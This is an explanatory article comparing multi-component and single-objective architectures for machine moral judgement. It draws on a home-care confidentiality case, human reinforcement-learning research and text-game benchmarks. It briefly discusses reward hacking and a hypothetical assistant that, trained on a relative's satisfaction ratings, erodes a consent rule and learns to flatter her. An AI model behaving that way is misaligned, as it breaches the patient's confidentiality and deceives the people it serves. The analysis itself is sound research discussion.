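# Multi-subsystem architectures for machine moral judgement compared with single-objective training

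## What is being compared?

Machine moral judgement is a computer system's verdict on whether an act is right, wrong, permitted or better than another, together with the reasons for that verdict. Most systems that give such verdicts today learned to do so through single-objective training, which adjusts a system to score as high as possible on one number. A multi-subsystem architecture instead has several parts that each produce their own evaluation or recommendation and can therefore disagree. A combination rule (a weighting, a vote, a priority order or a learned controller) turns their outputs into one decision. It is an open question whether such a system judges more reliably than one trained on a single objective, and whether the combination rule, which has to deliver a single decision, itself amounts to a single objective.

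### The home-care case

A home-care assistant, perhaps a robot, looks after a patient who lives alone. While reading her post aloud, it learns of a serious new diagnosis. Her daughter, who does the shopping and sorts the pills, does not know. The assistant can tell the family, stay silent, or ask the patient first.

Machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people, has an older problem with the same structure. In the Medication Dilemma, which *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) adopts from Anderson and colleagues, a care robot has reminded a resident to take a medicine. It must then choose whether to remind the resident again, report to an off-site care worker, or leave the resident alone.

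For a human doctor in the UK, the diagnosis case has a fairly clear answer. Under the General Medical Council's guidance, *Confidentiality*, the doctor should establish what the patient wants to share, with whom and in what circumstances, because people close to her may need information to help. If a patient with capacity to decide refuses, the doctor may encourage her to reconsider but must abide by the refusal unless disclosure is in the public interest, for instance because silence would put others at risk of death or serious harm. If she lacks that capacity and has never indicated otherwise, the doctor can reasonably assume that she would want those closest to her to know her general condition and prognosis.

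Asking first also fits what people in care say they want. *Patients with severe mental illness and the ethical challenges related to confidentiality* reviews interviews by Slade and colleagues in which every service user stressed that staff should obtain consent before telling carers anything. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found that the people around elder-care robots also put privacy first, even though they saw the benefits of a robot that uses personal information. But according to *Defining diagnostic disclosure in the acute care setting*, family preferences often drive disclosure in traditional cultures, and families often ask clinicians to hide the true diagnosis from the patient. Anyone evaluating the assistant's verdict therefore has to say which standard they are using.

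### Training on one number

Reinforcement learning is the plainest form of single-objective training. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, set out its standard parts. A state describes the situation: for the assistant it might record the diagnosis, who is in the room, whether the patient can decide for herself and what she has said about her family. An action leads, with some probability, to a new state, and brings a reward, a number that depends on the old state, the action and the new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, describe in its usual discounted form:

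J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In this set-up, asking the patient is valuable for what it reveals. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem called Cake or Death, which Knoks and Slavkovik examine. The agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and a third action asks a companion which is right. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the wrong act earns nothing, baking at once is worth 0.5 on average, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2, so the optimal agent asks.

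That is the sensible policy, and an assistant unsure of the patient's wishes could learn to ask in the same way. But Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, on this account, killing is morally right in the state where it brings the most reward. The set-up contains nothing besides the reward that could correct this. They also note that a single reward leaves just one respect in which an act can be good or bad. Telling the daughter is good for the patient's care and bad as a breach of confidence, but one number records only the balance. Adding up several rewards helps, though not in every case.

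Nobody can write down a reward for every sentence a language model might produce about the diagnosis. Developers therefore learn the reward from people. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the pipeline, a developer first trains the model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of the desired task, and then tunes it to preferences. The standard method for the last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to reproduce their choices. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer gets a score r and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

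P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than the alternative, raters are expected to choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) writes this objective as E[r(x, y)] − β·KL, where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the score, KL a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved, and β the weight of the penalty.

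Even the standard example of a single objective is a weighted sum of two aims, and the raters weighed many more before they chose an answer.

### Four meanings of "several subsystems"

Researchers have proposed at least four multi-part arrangements for moral judgement, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. It also matters whether designers combine the parts in the training signal, inside the trained model, or at the moment of decision.

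Some proposals combine decision systems that compute value differently. A model-free system values an action by how it has turned out before, while a model-based system values it by predicting its consequences. The first might put a low value on telling families because telling went badly in earlier homes, while the second might predict that this daughter will be upset for a day and then reorganise the pills. When the agent decides, an arbiter usually determines how much weight each estimate gets. Both systems can serve the same reward, so an agent can have two subsystems but only one objective.

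Other proposals keep several value objectives separate. The reward is a vector with one number for each objective, such as the patient's health, her confidence and her family's welfare. These objectives can be combined at almost any stage. The typical approach in language models, according to *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), is to train a reward model for each preference, add up their scores with weights, and train one language model on the sum. *MAVIS* (2025) describes a method in which developers train a separate language model for each objective and merge the models' parameters in proportion to the weights a person wants. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines the objectives while the model is writing. The base model proposes several continuations at each sentence or paragraph break, trained reward models score them for helpfulness,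 honesty and truthfulness, and a selection step picks among them without further training. MAVIS also mentions an alternative to summing, which maximises one objective while keeping every other above a threshold.

A third family places a moral component beside a goal-seeking agent. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) has an agent deliver a package across a narrow bridge, where people may be in the way or may have fallen into the river. An ethics module identifies these facts as morally relevant and uses rules to derive obligations from them, with a priority order for conflicts. If someone is on the bridge, a "shield" can block the moves that would push them off. If someone is drowning, a network trained for rescue can take over from the one trained for delivery. In the home-care case, such a module would remove "tell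 the family" from the available actions once the patient had refused. The moral component acts when the agent chooses what to do, and sometimes during learning as well. Tennant and colleagues describe a "normative supervisor" that filters an agent's actions during and after learning, so it also shapes what the agent learns.

Finally, the parts can represent different ethical theories. One language model assesses the diagnosis case as a utilitarian, another as a Kantian, and a vote or a judge determines the final decision. Such parts can also be used during training instead of at the time of the decision. In Constitutional AI, language models prompted with written principles give feedback on answers. That feedback is used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the single model that people use.

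The difference between one part and several is a matter of degree. A developer who sums three reward models ends up with one network trained on many values, with no identifiable part for confidentiality. The "team" in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) is a set of roles that all run on one language model with unchanging weights, and a panel of five ethical theorists may likewise be one network with five prompts. A useful measure of the difference is how long a disagreement between values stays visible. Summing the rewards fixes the trade-off between care and confidentiality before the assistant enters the house. If the scores are still separate when the assistant makes a decision, someone can see that the two values conflict in this particular home, and the assistant can have a rule for that situation, such as asking.

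### From written principles to learned values

Designs also differ in where their moral content comes from. Tennant and colleagues arrange them along a continuum, from hand-written principles to values learned entirely from data.

| Design | What people write down | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-based rules | The moral rules themselves | No moral content |
| Normative supervisor over a learning agent | The norms that filter actions | How to reach its goal with the actions that remain |
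| Reinforcement learning with moral rewards | A formula, such as the sum of both players' payoffs in a game | Which behaviour earns that reward |
| Constitutional AI | Principles, as prompts | How the principles bear on particular answers |
| RLHF | No moral principle | The values implicit in people's rankings |

They favour an approach between written rules and learned values. Written rules are easy to inspect, but no one has managed to define "harm" for every situation a robot may face, and rules can contradict one another. Learned values adapt better and reflect preferences that people cannot put into words, but they carry the risk of reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

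The number of parts in a design is independent of its place on this continuum. A weighted sum of learned reward models has several objectives and is at the learned end. Dargasz's agent is nearer the middle, because people write the form of its reasoning and the agent learns the particular rules from a moral judge's corrections. When a design with several parts outperforms RLHF, the improvement may come from the principles that someone wrote into it, and a single objective built from the same principles might have done as well.

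### What would count as reliable

A reliable moral judge gives acceptable verdicts on new cases, gives the same verdict when the wording changes or when it is under pressure, and responds to the reasons that matter.

Performance on new cases comes first because a system can do well on its training cases for poor reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik list failure to reproduce moral behaviour in new environments as one weakness of RLHF. Tennant and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes that designers left out of the reward, because an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward will score very well on that reward.

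Rewording is a simpler test, but a surprisingly hard one for language models. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the choice or order of words in a prompt can change a model's answer. The assistant's verdict should be the same whether someone asks about "informing next of kin" or "telling her daughter".

Pressure needs more care, because some changes of mind are correct. If the daughter only asks four times and loses her temper, the verdict should not change. But if she shows that her mother can no longer make the decision and that she has the legal authority to make it for her, the assistant should share what is relevant.

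Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most of its doctors have brown eyes. The act is fine, but the person does it for a bad reason. A tester can look for the same failure by changing one fact at a time. The patient's refusal, her capacity to decide and a serious danger to others should each be able to change the verdict, as they do under the GMC guidance, but the colour of the daughter's coat should not. An assistant that always stays silent would pass the rewording and pressure tests, so those tests are not enough on their own. Passing all four tests would still only be evidence about behaviour, because an assistant can have a good record of verdicts and little moral competence.

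### A fair comparison

A panel of models that does better on these tests than one model has probably also used more resources. A fair comparison holds data, model size, computation and prompting equal.

Matching the data includes matching the moral information, so if the ethics module contains a rule about consent, the single-objective agent needs the same rule somewhere in its reward, training examples or instructions. To match size, three specialised networks should be compared with one network of their combined size, not with one of the three. Prompting takes the least effort to equalise but is easy to forget. A single model told to consider the patient, the family and the duty of confidence before answering is a far stronger baseline than one asked only for a verdict. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reports in *PACE* that, in Wang and colleagues' work on reasoning tasks, a single agent with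 strong prompts almost matched the best discussion method.

Computation causes the most trouble in these comparisons. *At Equal Inference Cost* points out that a team with N roles makes about N model calls for each step a single agent takes, so giving both the same number of task runs gives the team roughly N times the computation. The paper instead counts calls and stops every team once it has used as many as the single agent did. Counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, is stricter because it includes what debaters read of one another's answers. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, K agents debating for T rounds use as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r separate answers, where r is the share of one answer's tokens used for writing it rather than reading the prompt. Five agents debating for two rounds, with r at one half, use as many tokens as 20 separate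 answers.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses 14 pairings of models and benchmarks from Choi and colleagues, on which a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy, a five-agent debate 71.5%, and a majority vote over five independent answers, without debate, 74.7%. The vote used the debaters' first-round answers, so it took less computation than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes that such studies can show that coordination helps only if the team beats a baseline with at least as many resources, and that a team brought no gain if a baseline with no more resources did as well.

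Equal budgets are hard to verify. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares systems by the thinking budget requested from the model, because the counts that providers report proved unreliable. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, the single agent wrote an average of 275 visible words, and the sequential arrangement wrote 569.

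All these figures come from tasks with a known right answer. A vote can settle which of three things the home-care assistant should do, but it cannot merge five sets of reasons into one. For such free-form answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes comparing debate with a different baseline, which generates several independent answers and then uses one further call to read them all and write the final one. This baseline uses the same total number of tokens as the debate.

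## Does human moral judgement come from several systems, and can a machine copy the arrangement?

One argument for building a machine moral judge from several parts rests on two claims about people. The first is that human moral judgement comes from several learning systems that correct one another, and the second is that this is why people cope tolerably well with unfamiliar cases. If both are true, a machine with the same arrangement might cope too. There is decent evidence for a version of the first claim, but the second is much less certain, and the inference from people to machines is less certain still.

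### Two ways to value an action

Suppose the home-care assistant has twice grabbed the patient's arm because she looked unsteady. Both times the grab bruised and upset her, and she would have been fine without help. Now she is about to step backwards off the top of the stairs, and only a hard grab will stop her. A good outcome scores +1 and a bad one scores −1.

A model-free system consults the record. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, use an update that amounts to

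Q_new = Q_old + α(R − Q_old)

Here Q is the stored value of the action, R is the outcome that followed, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the actual outcome and the one predicted by the stored value. With α at 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the first bruise lowers the value of grabbing to −0.5 and the second lowers it to −0.75. A model-free learner can store separate values for separate situations, but this assistant classes every case as "patient unsteady", so grabbing has the same value on the stairs as anywhere else.

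A model-based system looks ahead. As *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* sets out, it needs to represent where each action leads and how good it is to end up there. It then averages over the possible results:

Q_MB(action) = sum of P(result | action) × V(result)

If grabbing her arm has a 90% chance of preventing the fall, its value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Standing back makes the fall certain, so its value is −1.

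The usual model of human choice mixes the two estimates, with a weight w on the model-based one:

Q_total = w × Q_MB + (1 − w) × Q_MF

| | Model-free value | Model-based value | Mixture, w = 0.2 | Mixture, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab her arm | −0.75 | +0.80 | −0.44 | +0.025 |
| Stand back | 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

Standing back has the higher value at w = 0.2 and grabbing does at w = 0.5, with the switch at about w = 0.29. Models of human choice also allow for some randomness, so a person sometimes picks the option with the lower value. In the standard formula, called softmax, the chance of grabbing is 1 / (1 + e^−τd), where d is the value of grabbing minus the value of standing back, and a larger τ makes choices less random. With τ at 1, the assistant grabs her arm 44% of the time when w = 0.2 and 63% of the time when w = 0.5.

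Because the two systems use different information, they disagree, and each can make up for the other's mistakes. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) points out that a model-free learner goes wrong when its environment changes, because it has to revise its stored values gradually. A planner goes wrong when its model is wrong. If the assistant has misread the scene and the patient is only stepping back onto a landing, the low value it has learned for grabbing could stop it from grabbing her and causing a third bruise.

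### From two systems to three

Most people think it acceptable to flip a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Most also think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, although one person dies and five live in both cases. In an influential theory, Joshua Greene and colleagues argue that these judgements differ because emotion and reasoning compete, and pushing a man triggers a strong emotional response while flipping a switch does not.

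In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a different division, which Ayars (2016) sets out in detail and then criticises in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* Cushman objected that both sides of the contest involve feeling, since someone who wants to save the five also cares that they live. He therefore contrasted valuing outcomes with valuing actions. Model-based planning, which values outcomes, favours saving the five in both trolley cases. The model-free system, which values actions, gives pushing a low value because pushing people has usually ended in distress and punishment, whereas flipping switches has no such history.

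This works only if the stored values can attach to abstract actions. Few people have learned from bad experiences not to put powder in a drink, yet a theory of duty-based judgement has to explain why people condemn poisoning one person to save five. Cushman proposed that the model-free system can assign value to an action such as "harm a person", including the mental action of choosing harm as a step in a plan. The footbridge plan contains that step, unlike the switch plan. His account also requires people to learn these values by watching others, since few have ever pushed someone from a height. Ayars describes the evidence for that kind of learning as tentative.

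There is better evidence for an aversion to actions themselves. Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform pretend harms, such as smacking a baby doll or pointing a fake gun at the experimenter. People's blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would get hurt, and performing the actions was more aversive than watching them. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman then measured dislike of actions (stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife) separately from dislike of outcomes (seeing a footballer break a leg). Only dislike of actions predicted refusal to sacrifice one person to save several.

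*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013), published in the same year, gives a similar account and adds a third system, the Pavlovian one. This system makes people approach whatever predicts something good and withdraw or freeze at whatever predicts something bad. A person can learn new predictors, but the reactions are fixed. Crockett notes that computational models add up the three systems' values and turn the total into a probability of acting. Pushing a man predicts screams and gore, so the Pavlovian system adds weight to doing nothing.

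The Pavlovian system can also interfere with planning, because thinking through consequences is a series of internal actions that an unpleasant thought can cut short. Crockett uses this "pruning" to explain why people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. For example, saving the five might be worth +5 and the one death −1, with pruning halving the value of everything from the death onwards. If the man is standing on a side track, the rescue doesn't depend on his death, so only the value of the death is halved and flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If a trapdoor has to drop him in front of the trolley, the rescue depends on his death, so both values are halved and the act is worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Without pruning, each act would be worth 4.

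Crockett also cites physical evidence. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that seems to combine the systems' values, make fewer duty-based judgements in cases like pushing one person to save several. People make more of these judgements under stress or when their serotonin is raised, and researchers have linked serotonin to predictions of harm.

In *Weakness of Will*, Haas (2014) argues that people act against their better judgement because their Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed controllers interact poorly. This produces several kinds of weakness that feel the same to the person who has them. For example, a nurse who knows she should report a colleague's error may say nothing because she froze at the thought of a row, or because she has a long habit of keeping quiet. She could not tell which, but the remedies would differ. Haas has since extended the approach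 to moral cognition in general. She argues that explaining everyday moral judgement and its routine breakdowns takes three or more interacting systems, and that a habit system plus socially learned rules is not enough.

If Haas is right, some of the most ordinary moral failures come from having several systems, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to gain reliability by adding more. A person with only a planning system might still plan badly, but she would not freeze after planning well.

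Ayars raises three objections to the model-free part of the theory, and the first two also apply to Crockett. First, people find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong, so a moral judgement must involve more than aversion. Second, there was little evidence for the theory's predictions, for instance that people with different histories of reward and punishment would judge differently. Third, the explanation of why intention matters depends on assumptions that had not been defended, and a simpler explanation was available, that people follow an internal rule about harm as a means. The first objection matters most for machines. A stored value of −0.75 records that grabbing went badly but not why it would be wrong, and a moral judgement is supposed to include reasons.

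### Learning to avoid hurting someone else

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested whether people rely more on one system when someone else will suffer. Forty-one people attended a three-and-a-half-hour session, and the final analysis covered 9,792 choices by 36 of them.

On each trial a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone about 30% of the time. In the zone, the participant chose again between two pictures, and the result was either a moderately painful electric shock or no shock. The odds of a shock drifted throughout, so participants had to keep learning. In some blocks the shocks counted towards the participant and in others towards a stranger. At the end, the participant and the stranger each received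 10% of the shocks counted towards them.

The two systems respond differently to the unusual transitions. Suppose a participant picks picture A, which normally leads to the blue zone. This time it leads to the yellow zone, and the stranger gets a shock. A purely model-free learner avoids A next time, because choosing A ended in pain. A purely model-based learner picks A again, because the pain came from the yellow zone and A is the best way to stay out of it.

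Participants used both model-based and model-free control, but their choices were more model-free when the shocks went to the stranger. In the best-fitting model, the weight on model-based control was 0.55 for oneself and 0.45 for the stranger (p = 0.02). The difference came from trials that ended in pain. Participants switched more often after hurting the stranger than after hurting themselves, regardless of the route that had led to the shock. After trials without pain, there was no significant difference.

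Lockwood and colleagues think it unlikely that people simply make less effort for strangers, though they do not claim to have ruled it out. Reaction times did not differ between the two conditions, participants rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own, and general inattention should have affected the painless trials too.

The effect is modest, the sample was small, and the results only partly fit the theory of moral judgement. Participants who more firmly rejected harming one person to help several tended to be more model-free when learning to protect the stranger (r = 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would predict. But model-free learning also correlated with judging acts by how much suffering they cause, which earlier theorists had linked to the model-based system. Lockwood and colleagues suggest this is because model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes.

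The experiment also can't show that either system protects people better. When the researchers simulated purely model-free and purely model-based players, both accumulated about the same number of shocks. The task was good for telling the systems apart because neither had an advantage in it.

### The objection to dividing the mind in two

In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue that the two-system division hides much of how people learn. They accept that it has been productive but think researchers now force data into it.

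Part of their case is that behaviour is easy to mislabel. A planner that uses the wrong model, or forgets to update its goal, looks model-free. So does someone who remembers the last result and follows the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss". The main finding of the shock experiment was that participants switched more after the stranger had been hurt, and someone following this rule would do the same without any stored values. Lockwood and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that their models fitted choices for self and stranger equally well, so poor fit does not explain the difference. But they accept that participants may have used something slightly more complex than pure model-free learning.

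Collins and Cockburn also point out that neither system is a basic unit. Both must turn events into values and values into choices, and they may share the machinery for this. Other components, such as working memory, exploration and the way a learner divides the world into situations, fit neither label. In the stairs example, the assistant's low value for grabbing would have done no harm if the assistant had treated the top of the stairs as a separate situation, so the problem came as much from how it divided up situations as from its being model-free.

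The best reply is that a coarse division can still be useful, because one cannot describe how planning trains habits, or how habits guide planning, without telling them apart. I find this persuasive for the general distinction but much less so for the moral theory built on it, which needs planning to match concern for outcomes and habit to match concern for rules. Patil et al. (2021) offer some support for that match. Across eight studies, people with greater reasoning ability were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and this was unrelated to how much they cared about harm. But careful thought can evidently lead people to follow rules as well as to weigh outcomes. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, while their sensitivity to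 consequences rose in only one of three experiments.

None of this stops an engineer from writing a program with two separate systems, but it does weaken the argument for doing so to imitate humans. If human moral judgement has many overlapping parts, a machine with two or three of them copies a simplified theory of that judgement.

### Putting the arrangement into a machine

The idea of a machine that combines several systems to make moral judgements is older than this dispute. In 2010 Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen proposed using LIDA, a general architecture for artificial minds, to model moral decisions. In LIDA many specialised processes compete for attention, and the winning content is sent to all the others, so feelings, rules and deliberation can all influence the same decision. Haas later proposed "moral gridworlds", small simulated environments in which an agent would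 learn by reinforcement to value moral considerations. In her main example, the agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Both works were mainly proposals rather than tests of reliability.

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023) made a more direct attempt in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*. They observe that human moral decisions are often remarkably robust, and attribute this partly to people's use of both moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning. Their architecture learns how much weight to give each. It is called "meta-control" because the controller chooses a way of deciding, rather than weighing two estimates of the same action.

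In the case of the patient's diagnosis, the procedure would work roughly as follows. Under the rule "do not disclose without consent", the assistant would stay silent. Under cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs the daughter's help against the patient's embarrassment, it would tell the daughter. The controller chooses between the two strategies using a learned value for each, and the assistant acts on the chosen one. The controller then raises that strategy's value if things turn out better than expected and lowers it if they turn out worse.

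Tahmasebi and colleagues, who include all three designers of the architecture, give a simple form of this learning in equations. It is the model-free update from the stairs example, with "follow the rule" and "weigh costs and benefits" in place of physical actions. If both strategies start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.3, one disclosure that turns out well raises the value of cost-benefit reasoning to 0.3, and a second raises it to 0.51. With τ at 1, the assistant's chance of choosing cost-benefit reasoning in the next conflict rises from 50% to about 62%, even if that conflict is about something other than confidentiality, such as whether to tell the patient a comforting lie.

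People do seem to learn in roughly this way. Maier, Cheung and Lieder confirmed their model's predictions in a large online experiment on human moral learning. They then ran a bigger study, *Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (2026), with 2,328 participants across four experiments. Participants faced a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and cost-benefit reasoning the other. They saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. Over just 13 choices, they moved towards whichever strategy had produced better results. Computational modelling indicated that many of them had learned about the strategies in general, not only about particular acts. The learning carried over to donation decisions with real consequences. In an earlier version of the work, *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past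 Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024), it also carried over to a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes.

These results partly supply the evidence Ayars said was missing, since people with different histories of outcomes came to decide differently, but they do not show that the learning was model-free. To test that, Tahmasebi and colleagues built a moral version of the two-stage task. A participant has to direct a runaway wagon full of pathogens onto one of two tracks. One track leads to a reservoir, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills roughly 2% of those who catch it. The other is closed by order of the railway, and a colleague is working on it. The rule-based choice is the reservoir track, which spares the colleague and obeys the closure sign. The cost-benefit choice is the closed track, which risks one life instead of about two. A faulty computer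 sends the wagon the wrong way 30% of the time, which serves as the task's rare transition.

The 130 participants in the final sample made 125 decisions each and showed both kinds of learning, with an average weight of 45% on model-based learning. But the effects were small, and most participants usually repeated their previous choice. When the computer had carried out that choice, they repeated it about 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one. When it had not, the rate was about 89% whatever the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that, because the same dilemma came up every time, some participants may have learned about a particular track or key rather than a moral strategy.

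The architecture is a credible account of how people learn to balance rules against consequences. Maier, Cheung and Lieder suggest, based on its fit to human behaviour, that it could also make machines safer, but their experiments measured people. Testing the benefit to machines would require training the controller and an equally well-informed single network, then moving both into a setting where the old balance is wrong. A good fit to people cannot replace that comparison, because people also learn bad lessons from lucky outcomes, and a faithful model of human learning would learn them too.

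### The controller's single signal

The most serious objection to the architecture is that it reintroduces single-objective training at the top level. The controller picks whichever of the two strategies has scored better, and the score is a single number.

The wagon model scores every good outcome as +1 and every bad one as −1, so a colleague's death counts the same as an explosion that infects a hundred people. Tahmasebi and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, and it is reasonable in a model of how participants learn. In a machine that acted on what it learned, the same assumption would be a moral judgement about how bad each outcome is, and the controller could not revise it.

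A defender can answer that the number only chooses between strategies, so the content of the consent rule stays the same whatever the scores. But suppose the assistant's outcome signal is the daughter's satisfaction rating, and she is pleased whenever the assistant tells her things and annoyed whenever it refuses. The value of cost-benefit reasoning then drifts towards +1 and the value of the rule towards −1. With τ at 2, the assistant now follows the consent rule in only about 2% of conflicts, even though the rule's wording hasn't changed.

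The defence still partly holds. An inspector could see the weight on the rule fall and investigate, which would be much harder with a single network trained on the same ratings. The damage may also be limited, because the controller can only move between two strategies that a designer chose, whereas a single network could learn any behaviour that raises the ratings, such as flattering the daughter. But that limit holds only if cost-benefit reasoning gets its idea of costs and benefits from something other than the daughter's ratings. If it also predicts those ratings, it will recommend flattery as soon as flattery is among its options.

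Another reply is that people also learn from outcomes, and their morality survives. In human experiments, participants changed how they resolved moral conflicts after 13 outcomes that an experimenter had arranged, and the change carried over to their donations. Such learning is adaptive if the outcomes are representative, but it allows someone who selects the outcomes to manipulate moral judgement. *Moral decision making on the fly* describes two further experiments in which participants learned novel moral rules from corrective feedback. The quality of what they learn also depends on who gives the feedback.

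The design also rests on a consequentialist assumption, that rules should be judged by their results. Tahmasebi and colleagues note that rules can lead to better consequences than cost-benefit reasoning where people often misjudge what their actions will do. That is a good reason to keep rules, but it still judges them by their results. Someone who thinks the patient has a right to confidentiality will not accept that the right is weakened because several disclosures turned out well. In her view, the controller already favours consequences over rules because it uses results to choose between them, and this objection is separate from whether the assistant acts for the right reasons.

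A designer could stop the rule's weight from falling too far by setting a minimum, or could exempt some rules from learning. But then the patient's protection would come from that fixed limit, and the learned balance between the systems would have to stay within it.

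## Does a separate moral component restrain an agent better than one reward?

The simplest kind of separate moral component is a fixed limit on what an agent may do. The agent still learns from its reward, but the limit is not part of that reward. In text games, agents with such a component do fewer wrong things and often lose little of their score. It is much less clear that a separate component works better than putting the same moral information into the reward, because the two benchmarks that allow a comparison give opposite results.

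### Three ways to attach the component

Suppose the daughter asks the home-care assistant how her mother is before her mother has said what she wants her family to know. The assistant, which learned its task from the daughter's ratings, scores telling her everything at 8, asking her mother first at 5 and saying nothing at 3, so it tells her. A moral classifier, a network trained to recognise wrongdoing, estimates the probability that each act is wrong as 0.9 for telling, 0.45 for asking (which it partly misclassifies as prying) and 0.2 for silence.

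A designer can use these estimates to alter the action scores. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, subtract a fixed penalty c from any action whose estimate f is above a threshold:

Q′(action) = Q(action) − c if f(action) > threshold; otherwise Q′(action) = Q(action)

With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 2, the score for telling drops to 6, which is still the highest. With a penalty of 10 it drops to −2, and the assistant asks the patient. The threshold filters out noise in the classifier's estimates. If the designer instead subtracted 10 times the estimate from every action's score, telling would score −1, asking 0.5 and silence 1, so the classifier's error about asking would make the assistant stay silent. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried this proportional version, and their agents behaved worse and made less progress with it.

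Blocking removes the forbidden action before the agent chooses. Under a rule against disclosure without consent, the assistant can only ask (5) or stay silent (3), so it asks. If the daughter's gratitude raises the score for telling her to 20, a penalty of 10 still leaves telling her with the highest score, at 10, and the assistant tells her. A block would prevent this at any score. But if other rules forbid waking the patient to ask and misleading the family by silence, the assistant has no permitted action, and the designer has to supply a fallback.

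Switching uses two complete policies. Alongside the task policy, the designer trains a second policy to respect consent, which might score telling at −6, asking at 7 and silence at 2. The second policy takes control when medical information is at stake, and the task policy keeps control when the daughter asks about the shopping. Unlike blocking, switching doesn't depend on how the task policy ranks the remaining actions. The blocked assistant asked the patient only because asking was its next-best way of pleasing the daughter. If the task policy had scored asking at 1, the blocked assistant would have kept quiet, but the switching assistant would still have asked.

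The switch can be a written rule or something the agent learns. Noothigattu and colleagues built a learned switch for Pac-Man, an approach they called policy orchestration. One policy was trained on the game's score, which includes points for eating ghosts, and the other on demonstrations by players who left the ghosts alone. At each step, a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option scores best in which circumstances, picked one of the two. An observer can see which policy is selected at any moment, which is an advantage over a single network. But the bandit learns from its own score, so it has the same problem as the controller that chose between moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning.

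### What happened in text games

Hendrycks and colleagues released their method with Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark of 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. Annotators spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code and rating each morally significant action a player could take on a scale of 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. They labelled an act immoral if it had a bad aspect, even one that other considerations might outweigh. The games' points are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert human walkthroughs are immoral.

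The reward-only agent, CALM, uses a small language model to propose commands and a second network to learn which of them earn reward. The artificial conscience is RoBERTa-large, another language model, which the researchers trained on everyday moral judgements. It reads each command as a short sentence beginning with "I" and scores how immoral the command is. The researchers set the penalty at 10, which in practice bans any command the conscience flags. Each agent played every game from five starting points. The immorality figures below are the total severity of an agent's wrongs against others in an episode, and progress is the share of the remaining points it earned.

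| Agent in Jiminy Cricket | Immorality | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier alters the action scores | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels lower the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
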